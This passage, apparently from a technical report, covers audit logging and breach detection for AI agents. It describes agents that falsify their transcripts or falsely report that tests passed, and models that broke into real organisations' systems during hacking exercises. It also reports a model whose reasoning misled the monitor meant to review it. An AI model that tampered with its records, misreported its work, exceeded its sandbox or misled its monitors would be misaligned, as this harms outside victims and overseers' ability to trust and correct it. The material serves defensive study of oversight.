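The tree can also show that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Tuesday's root is then made by joining Monday's root to the fingerprint of the four new entries and hashing the result. An auditor who has both roots needs only that one fingerprint to confirm that Monday's entries are unchanged. Other numbers of entries require a few more fingerprints, but the proof stays short.

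Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that search results are complete. Each point in the tree includes the largest row count among the entries below it, and the hashes cover those counts. The server can then prove that it has returned every query over 1,000 rows, because the auditor can see that each branch the server skipped has a maximum no higher than 1,000. This would stop a dishonest log server from leaving the 02:31 query out of search results, but only if the query had reached the log.

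### Recent systems for agents

Developers of agent logs have mostly combined these older techniques. *Right to History* (2026) uses Merkle-tree logs, which already protect website certificates, to record agents' actions. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a timestamp from an outside service to the record of each agent run.

Making a log tamper-evident adds little time compared with how long an agent waits for a model. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing a blockchain deposit took about 30 milliseconds once every 100 events, and the software could do this in the background. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recorder handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, although it was 93 times slower than adding items to an ordinary list in memory.

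In *aiAuthZ*, a company can erase personal data, such as a customer's message, and still verify the chain, because each row's hash covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself.

### Entries that nobody wrote

None of these techniques can reveal an event that never entered the log. In 2025, for example, a security researcher found that Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot could read files without leaving an audit entry.

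Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log lists three external emails with attachments and passes verification. The mail server, which a different team runs, recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The log's entries are unchanged (integrity), but it may not have an entry for every event (completeness).

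Zhao proves that stronger signatures cannot close this gap. If an agent sends two emails with a person's approval and logs both, its log is the same whether or not it also sent a third email without approval and left it out. No test that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases, so the firm can't use the log alone to confirm that a person approved every email. To disprove that claim, the firm needs only one authenticated email with no matching approval, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

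To confirm the claim, the firm needs an independent record that would show any unapproved email. Confinement can supply one if the sandbox lets mail out only through one server and the agent can't alter that server's log. The log will then cover every email the agent sends.

### A recorder outside the agent's reach

In a conventional operating system, the kernel (the core that controls all other programs) writes the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that with agents, the process under audit writes the transcript, into files that the agent's own tools can modify. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators found some agents had altered their own transcripts.

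In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outside recorder helps. They made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The software kept a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs because the software had computed the fingerprints from the false record.

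The researchers had placed a second recorder outside that software. It logged all traffic to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the two records. Anything found only in the outside record had been omitted from the agent's record, and anything found only in the agent's record had been invented or rewritten. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

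Reading the agent's record carefully was a poor substitute for using an outside recorder. The best AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. A record can also be false without bad intent. The outside recorder showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, had dropped rejected replies from the record in 19 of 28 runs, including tool calls that the model had requested.

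Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Their tests covered only five coding tools and tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to longer or different work. The outside recorder also depends on the operator being honest, because the operator could rewrite both records. To check for this, the researchers compared the records of 708 calls with the model provider's copies, and all of them matched.

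The retailer already has most of what it needs for such a comparison. Its database, mail server and firewall can each send their logs to a store that the agent's credentials cannot open. The firewall log will then show the 02:33 upload even if the transcript does not, and a host log will show whether the agent really ran a script it claims to have run. The people who manage the agent should not also manage the store, because someone who stole one administrator's password could then change both the transcript and the logs.

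### Whether an entry was true

A valid fingerprint shows that an entry has not changed since the software hashed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports of their work with logs of what they did. A hash chain would have preserved one agent's claim that all tests had passed, even though the agent's log contained only file reads and text searches.

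An outside recorder can also receive false information. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, software changed the result of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it held the exit code, the number a program uses to signal success or failure. But an exit code doesn't show what a program printed, so a false figure in the output of a successful program could go unnoticed.

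Approvals raise a similar problem. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for it. A better record would come from that server and name the recipient and the exact attachment. Even that record would show only that someone using the person's account had approved the email, not whether they had read the attachment.

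## How does a log reveal a breach?

The retailer's agents make about 16,000 tool calls a day, far more than anyone will read, so software has to pick out the few entries a person should look at. The five main ways to do this are fixed rules, thresholds, profiles of normal behaviour, decoys, and combining several weak signs.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes an event that is suspicious whenever it happens. For the support agent, such an event might be a logon with its key from outside the retailer's network, or a connection to a server on a list of known malicious addresses. Rules need no history, so they work from the first day. They are also fast. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection methods on a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. One processor core could check about a million log entries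 a second against 29 such rules.

Those rules detected 73% of the simulated attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, because harmless work often matches a suspicious pattern. Tuning reduces the false alarms, but rules remain weak against attacks that nobody has described. Canale tuned a set of rules for a simulation with 16 types of attack, then added ten more types. The tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the original types and 22% of the new ones.

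A published rule shows what such a description looks like in practice. Splunk sells software for searching logs, and Splunk's *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage* is a rule for Ollama, a program that runs AI models on a company's own machines. Its stated purpose is to detect someone who repeatedly asks the server for details of its models, such as their configuration and built-in instructions. Once an hour, the search does the following:

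1. Extract the sender's address, the path requested and the response time from each log line.
2. Keep only requests that took more than 55 seconds.
3. Group them by sender, path and 15-minute period.
4. Count each group and calculate its average response time.
5. Rate the group "high" if the average exceeds 50 seconds, "medium" if it exceeds 40, and "low" otherwise.

The search doesn't match its stated purpose, because it selects slow requests instead of repeated ones and never checks whether the path relates to model details. It would miss a hundred quick requests for a model's configuration, but could raise an alert for one long answer to an ordinary question. It also rates every result "high", because step 2 has already removed anything that took 55 seconds or less.

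Splunk labels the rule experimental, leaves it off by default and lists its automated tests as failing. Splunk also warns that health checks and monitoring dashboards may trigger it. A company should therefore test any rule by replaying a recorded attack before relying on it.

### Thresholds

A threshold is a limit on a quantity, such as 1,000 rows in one query or 20 failed logons in ten minutes. The 02:31 query, at 41,800 rows, would have far exceeded that row limit. Limits on errors are useful because intruders who don't know a system tend to try things that fail, like the upload at 02:33.

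A thief could avoid detection by staying within the limit, reading the retailer's whole customer table in 42 queries of no more than 1,000 rows each. Legitimate work can also exceed the limit. If a nightly backup reads the whole table, the retailer has to exempt the backup account, and a thief who steals that account's key will be exempt too.

### Profiles of normal behaviour

A profile replaces the limit shared by all accounts with one based on each account's history. Denning's 1987 model describes such a system. Each log record lists a subject (a user or program), an action, an object, any error, the resources used and the time. The system keeps a profile for each pattern of interest, such as the support agent's reads of the customer table. When a record arrives, the system updates the matching profile and reports an anomaly if the new value is abnormal.

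Denning listed several tests for what counts as abnormal. One of the simplest resembles Anderson's and flags anything more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a busy agent normally reads 40 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and the retailer sets *d* to 4. The upper limit is then 40 + 4 × 10 = 80. If the agent reads 400 records in an hour, the distance from the mean is:

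(400 − 40) / 10 = 36 standard deviations

This is far outside the normal range, whatever the distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, which Denning used, a value at least *d* standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1/*d*². For 36 standard deviations, that is at most 1 in 1,296.

The rate of false alarms at a limit of four standard deviations depends heavily on how the hourly counts are distributed. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 1 in 16 ordinary hours to fall outside the limit, or 1.5 false alarms a day. If the counts followed a normal distribution, there would be one false alarm in nearly two years. Real workloads usually fall between the two, so the retailer should test the limit on past logs before using it.

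The agent read 360 more records than usual. A thief who took those 360 at five an hour would need three days and would raise the average hourly count from 40 to 45, only half a standard deviation. A thief with the keys of 40 such agents could take nine records through each in a single hour, which would raise the average count per agent to 49. In both cases, an agent's hourly count would probably never reach 80.

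Adding up the counts can expose this. Random variation partly cancels out in a total, so if *E* extra records are spread over *n* hours or *n* accounts, the distance from the mean is:

*E* / (10 × √*n*) standard deviations

This gives 360 / (10 × √72) = 4.2 for the three-day theft, just over the limit, and 5.7 for the 40 accounts. But a thief who took two records an hour would need 180 hours, and the total for that period would be only 2.7 standard deviations above normal.

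The formula also assumes that the counts vary independently, which they often don't. For example, a sale brings more tickets to every agent at once. If all 40 counts rose and fell together, the standard deviation of their total would be 400, and 360 extra records would be within normal variation.

*NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes an early system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used a longer window. Its software compared weekly profiles of each user and of the whole network with rules written by experts. With weekly totals, the alert can arrive days after the theft began. But a thief copying five records an hour would need 348 days to copy all 41,800 rows, which gives the other methods many chances to detect the theft.

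A system also needs to profile the right quantity. In Canale's simulation, reads of a whole database table, like the 02:31 query, escaped every method that kept false alarms to a manageable number. Canale then profiled how many rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and added a similar profile for bytes copied between data centres. These profiles detected 29 of the 39 bulk reads and transfers without adding a false alarm. Profiles that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 unusual transfers. Canale designed the new profiles after seeing what the earlier methods missed, so they would probably do less well against a theft nobody had anticipated.

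### Canaries

A canary is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The retailer could add 20 fictitious customers to its table. No ticket will concern them, so a single read can trigger an alert, with no need for a limit or a history. The 02:31 query would have read all 20.

Canaries also work against slow theft, because they depend on which records a thief reads, not how fast. Someone who reads a tenth of the table at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of reading at least one of the 20 canaries. Canaries fail against a thief who looks up only one particular customer's record.

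Backups read decoy records too, which can set off false alarms. A fake key in a configuration file causes fewer of them, since a backup copies the file but never tries to log on with the key. AI agents make decoys harder to place, because an agent asked to search a folder may open everything in it. A decoy is therefore most informative in a location that the agent's work should never require it to open.

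### Weak signals from several layers

Correlation combines events that would not justify an alert individually. In one of Canale's designs, the software keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each account or machine. When a suspicious event of weight *w* occurs, it updates the score:

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

The system gives lower weights to events that happen often. Suppose it gives 0.3 to a logon from an unfamiliar address with the support agent's key, 0.4 to the large query and 0.45 to the blocked upload. The score rises from 0.3 to 0.58 and then to 0.77. Canale set the alert level at 0.7, so the three events together raise an alert, though none would have done so alone.

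The scores also fade, halving every six hours in this design. If the same three events happened 12 hours apart, the score would end at 0.51 and there would be no alert. Keeping scores for longer can help, but it can also increase false alarms, which rose from about 10 a day to 120 when Canale increased the half-life from one hour to 24.

An intruder may also change identity, for example by using an employee's laptop to obtain an agent's key. Canale's most effective version passed part of each event's weight to linked identities, such as the laptop's owner. Among attacks that left traces in two or more layers, this raised the share detected from 62% to 81% at the same limit of ten false alarms a day.

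The method depends on accurate records of who owns which device and key. Without the list of devices, the version that combined signals for each identity raised 64% more false alarms. The simulation also logged every layer, which few companies can do. On 58 days of real logon records from Los Alamos, where a team of testers had staged intrusions, Canale's systems found the testers' activity only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. Those records came from a single source, so the systems had little to correlate.

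### Theft of model weights

All five methods can help with the 03:05 entry, in which Lopez's account copied 61 GB of model weights. The storage, network and cloud logs record the read, the transfer and any disk snapshot. The simplest useful rule is to send an alert when any account reads the weights, other than the accounts used by the backup job and the servers that run the model. Canale's simulated thefts included unusually large reads, an employee's personal job loading the company's main model, and traffic to a new destination.

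Model weights are large, which makes a quick theft easy to notice. But a program sending 24 KB a second could move 61 GB in 30 days, so the retailer should add up outgoing traffic to each destination over weeks as well as hours.

RAND's table of controls for model weights includes encryption, restricted access, separate networks and an inventory of models, but has no entry for logging who reads the weights. It does recommend checking the weights' hashes, which can reveal that a file was altered but not that it was copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

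A company can also plant a decoy model that triggers an alert when someone loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy saved in pickle, a common file format for Python programs. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, a weakness normally used to attack whoever opens the file. NVIDIA's engineers add code that looks up a unique internet hostname, and a monitoring service sends the alert when it receives a request for that name. The model otherwise works normally. The engineers leave the file in a private store where authorised staff are unlikely to load it.

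The alert comes only when someone loads the file on a machine that can reach the internet, which may be long after the file was copied. It shows that somebody had access to the decoy's location, but not that they took the real weights. The design also requires a file format that can run code, and NVIDIA itself prefers safer formats such as safetensors, which can't run code. A company that uses a safer format can still put a decoy file beside the real weights and set an alert on the storage log for any read of it.

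### Copying a model through its public interface

In distillation (training one model on another's answers), each request looks like ordinary use. Detection therefore depends on patterns across many requests and accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. A limit on each account would have been of little use, because the average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach.

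The accounts were suspicious as a group. Those that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Hundreds of accounts could send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's accounts redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

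One reselling service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the distillation traffic among other customers' unrelated requests. Anthropic used network addresses and details attached to the requests to identify the companies. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's report includes no log data, so outsiders can't check the attributions or work out how often its detectors flag honest customers.

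Three US security agencies made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and urges AI companies to compare activity across providers because the campaigns spread their requests among several. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's warning signs, which include constant use and new accounts that quickly reach their maximum usage. A legitimate customer-support agent also runs day and night, so constant use is not enough evidence on its own.

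Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and distillation a neutral method that model companies everywhere use, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also said some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

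Anthropic and the US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models. According to a Reuters investigation carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, the practice is not illegal and is common in other countries. The dispute is over permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

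Reuters also describes a project that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published openly in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. These methods would not detect a project that small, because 5,000 requests would not stand out in a large provider's logs.

### Using language models to check alerts

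Security teams now use language models for some log analysis. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University argues in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that logs contain too much for any person to follow. He says models could read them continuously, although the models can be unreliable. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July 2026 break-in.

Usually, rules and profiles still produce the alerts, and a model then selects the ones a person should see. Canale's version gives the model the alert, up to 25 of the log entries behind it, and details of the accounts involved. The model returns a verdict, a confidence level and the entries it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closes the alert.

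Two studies tested models on small collections of cases. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared models with two conventional tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch, on 75 log scenarios. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) asked models to separate real attacks from false alarms in two public datasets.

| Test data | Detector | Attacks found | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 log scenarios | OpenSearch | 13 of 51 | 0 of 24 |
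| 75 log scenarios | Wazuh | 16 of 51 | 1 of 24 |
| 75 log scenarios | Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 of 51 | 1 of 24 |
| 75 log scenarios | Llama | 45 of 51 | 2 of 24 |
| 100 alerts | GPT-4o mini | 43 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 100 alerts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| 35 alerts | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 16 of 30 |
| 35 alerts | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 30 |

The better models did well, but none of these collections resembles live traffic. Attacks made up 68% of the log scenarios and half of the 100 alerts, while almost everything in a real log is harmless. On real logs, flagging even 2 in 24 harmless cases could overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

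Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a more realistic test. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a network under attack and gave models 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. For each alert, the models had to decide what to search for in the surrounding logs. They missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts across five common ways of organising their work.

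The main mistake was treating an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack. When the searches for an attack alert returned nothing, four of the five methods dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 errors this way but introduced 79 new ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to close an alert. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and flagged about 1% of the harmless ones.

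The attack alerts behind that result were unusually easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, a security team could have escalated only the alerts from those two rules and missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. Ordinary web servers produce such errors all the time, so neither approach would necessarily do as well elsewhere.

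In Canale's simulation, which had a wider range of attacks, the models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The figure of 12 is for Gemini 4, which is much newer than the models in the table, so the problem has not disappeared with better models.

Limiting the model's authority helped more. In Canale's final design, high-risk alerts go straight to people, and the model can close other alerts only with high confidence. This design detected 61% of all attacks with about six false alarms a day, and the model caused none of the misses. On three newly generated simulations, it detected 57%, and the model caused four misses. For types of attack not used in tuning, the whole system detected only 17%, mostly because the rules that run before the model missed the rest.

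Better data would make such results easier to trust. *CORTEX* (2025) released records of security analysts' investigations at real companies, including each search and its result.

### Detecting abnormal agent runs

Researchers have also looked for attacks in the agents' own tool-call logs. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on 605 normal runs and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed what the agent sent to its tools, what came back, or both. Zavrak measured the chance that a detector would score a random attacked run higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

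Detectors that used only the name of each tool, the length of its reply and a short code for the request scored 0.64, while those that used the text of requests and replies scored up to 0.975. The best of these found 93% of the attacked runs and flagged 7% of the normal ones, which would mean about 140 false alarms a day at the retailer's 2,000 tickets. If the retailer protects privacy by storing only hashes of its agents' inputs and outputs, as described earlier, a detector that works from the stored log loses most of its evidence.

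The attacks in this collection mainly changed the content of tool calls, not their order. Runs in which the attacker replaced a single value, such as a file name, were hard to detect, and one of Zavrak's detectors found 37% of them. On a second collection, with shorter runs and subtler attacks, the detector that had found 93% dropped to 64% and flagged 27% of normal runs.

Zavrak also found that using the same tasks in the training and test data can inflate results in this field. This overlap raised the score without text from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. Even the stricter tests used research data in which all the attacked runs came from one model and the normal runs from eight, so the detectors may have partly learned that one model's style.

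*TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to Denning's approach. It learns the usual sequence of steps for each kind of task and checks new runs against it. Zavrak reports that it scored above 0.94 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But its developers tested it on their own benchmark, and it needs labelled examples for each kind of task. It might therefore suit a support agent that handles a few types of ticket better than a general assistant, whose tasks may never repeat.

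Many of these detectors assess a run only as a whole, and Zavrak's works only after the run has finished. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes others that flag a particular agent or check a proposed tool call against the user's request. A detector that checks proposed calls could examine the 41,800-row query before the database returned any rows.

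## How many alerts are real, and how many breaches are missed?

A detector that catches 99% of breaches and flags only 1% of harmless sessions can still raise about a thousand false alarms for every real one, because the base rate, the share of sessions that are breaches, is usually tiny.

Suppose a company's AI systems handle a million sessions a day, and ten of those sessions are breaches. On average, the detector flags 9.9 of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 sessions, or about 10,000, so only about one alert in a thousand comes from a breach.

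### The share of alerts that are real

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of breaches that the detector flags, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Out of *N* sessions, *Nbd* produce real alerts and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* produce false ones. *N* cancels, which leaves:

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

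With *b* = 0.00001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, the result is 0.00099, or about 0.1%.

For half of the alerts to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so *f* = *bd* / (1 − *b*). Here, *f* is 0.0000099, or about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sessions.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
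| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one real alert every ten days. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) therefore concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. Axelsson compares this to a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

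The same formula shows how misleading results from a small test collection can be. In *From Noise to Signal*, 96% of Llama's alerts were real. With one breach per 100,000 sessions, only one in 9,400 of the same detector's alerts would be real.

Whether a company can cope with its alerts depends on how many there are as well as the share that are real. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would take more than 100 people a full working day. The retailer handles 2,000 tickets a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give it two false alarms a day. It could check both in ten minutes, which is manageable even if a year passes without a breach.

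A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes a detector useless. In the example above, each alert multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to about 1 to 1,000 after one alert, 1 to 10 after two, and nearly 10 to 1 after three. This works only if the alerts are independent. If a nightly backup sets off the same rule three times, the second and third alerts add no evidence. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as successful detections. Such an analysis could find repeated causes like this backup.

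### Two-stage review

Reading every session carefully would take too long, so large searches usually have two stages. A fast filter selects anything that might be a breach, then a person or a capable model checks the selection more slowly and accurately.

Suppose the filter flags 95% of breaches and 2% of harmless sessions. It passes about 20,000 of the million sessions to the reader, including 9.5 of the ten breaches. The reader then flags 90% of the breaches it receives and one harmless session in 1,000. That leaves about 8.6 real alerts and 20 false ones, so 30% are real. If each careful reading costs five cents, the company spends about $1,000 a day on them, compared with $50,000 if the reader checked every session.

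The price of this saving is lower recall, the share of all breaches that a search finds. The recall of the whole search is the product of the two stages:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Even a perfect reader would raise this only to 0.95, because nobody reads the sessions the filter discards. The filter should therefore flag too much rather than too little.

The two stages also need to make different mistakes. If the filter and the reader both treat any large database read as suspicious, both will flag harmless backups. The reader might then flag 5% of the harmless sessions it receives instead of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 20.

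A company can run two detectors side by side to miss fewer breaches, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each misses 20% of breaches, together they miss only 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% when they miss the same breaches.

### Anthropic's searches for its own incidents

AI companies use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well their models can hack. The model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

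Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the end of the second. The instructions for the exercises, which an outside partner called Irregular had built, said there was no internet access. A misconfiguration had left access open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. A fourth incident became known in August.

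| Model | Runs | What happened | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data | July |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | July |
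| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | August |

The victims had not reported the incidents. Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had detected the activity. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. PyPI, the public repository where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed it within an hour. But Anthropic traced the package to its model only through its own search, weeks or months later.

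Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the July search missed the fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The incident had taken place in January (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered it, because it was not among them.

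Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Known breaches were much rarer in the second search than in the first. In the first, six runs out of 141,006 were breaches, or one in 23,500. In the second, the seven known runs were one in 69 million of all the transcripts, and at most one in 1.3 million of those that Claude reviewed. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

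The second search found the four known incidents again, which shows that it could detect breaches of that kind. This is weaker evidence about how many others it missed. If the incidents are independent, a search with recall *r* (the share of breaches it finds) would find all four with probability *r*⁴. That probability is 24% at a recall of 70%, and about 5% at a recall of 47%.

This calculation also assumes that undiscovered breaches resemble the known ones. All four known incidents happened in one partner's exercises and involved the open internet, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. If a model misused an internal service, its transcript might contain no public address, and the first stage would then discard that transcript. The result also does not rule out less serious incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate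 case that the result does not cover, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its own testing of Mythos 5 after deliberately giving the model internet access.

### How a model's reasoning misled its monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its routine monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. Its offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, using a Claude model and a second filter. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that model's incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

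Removing the reasoning can make the monitor miss an incident. With the reasoning, the monitor would have caught the internal research model, but only because that model eventually wrote that it had caused real harm. Without it, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not make the harm clear. For Opus 4.7, it flagged about half of the actions during the attack. On these results, running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

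Another Anthropic safeguard checks each action before Claude's coding tool carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's case looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the safeguard's instructions allowed. Combining this safeguard with the monitor that ignores reasoning would therefore help little with incidents of that kind, since both depend on actions that look harmful.

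Anthropic's staff made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July they wrote that the models had attacked real systems because the models believed those systems were simulated. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It had shown Mythos 5's tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. It describes biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

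Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can stop a run, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built them after the July discoveries, so catching this behaviour is a weaker test than catching an unfamiliar incident.

### METR's review and Anthropic's position

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe. It argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in Anthropic's models. If that is wrong, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, but said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

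On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were effective. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

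They also concluded, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider relying on the public report would therefore probably overestimate the monitoring's recall.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

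Anthropic accepts that its monitoring has weaknesses. It says it is working to make the offline monitor harder to mislead, and that it now applies offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. It also argues that no single safeguard should have to catch everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Under a separate agreement, METR is investigating the four incidents and can examine transcripts from outside the incident periods.

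### Estimating recall

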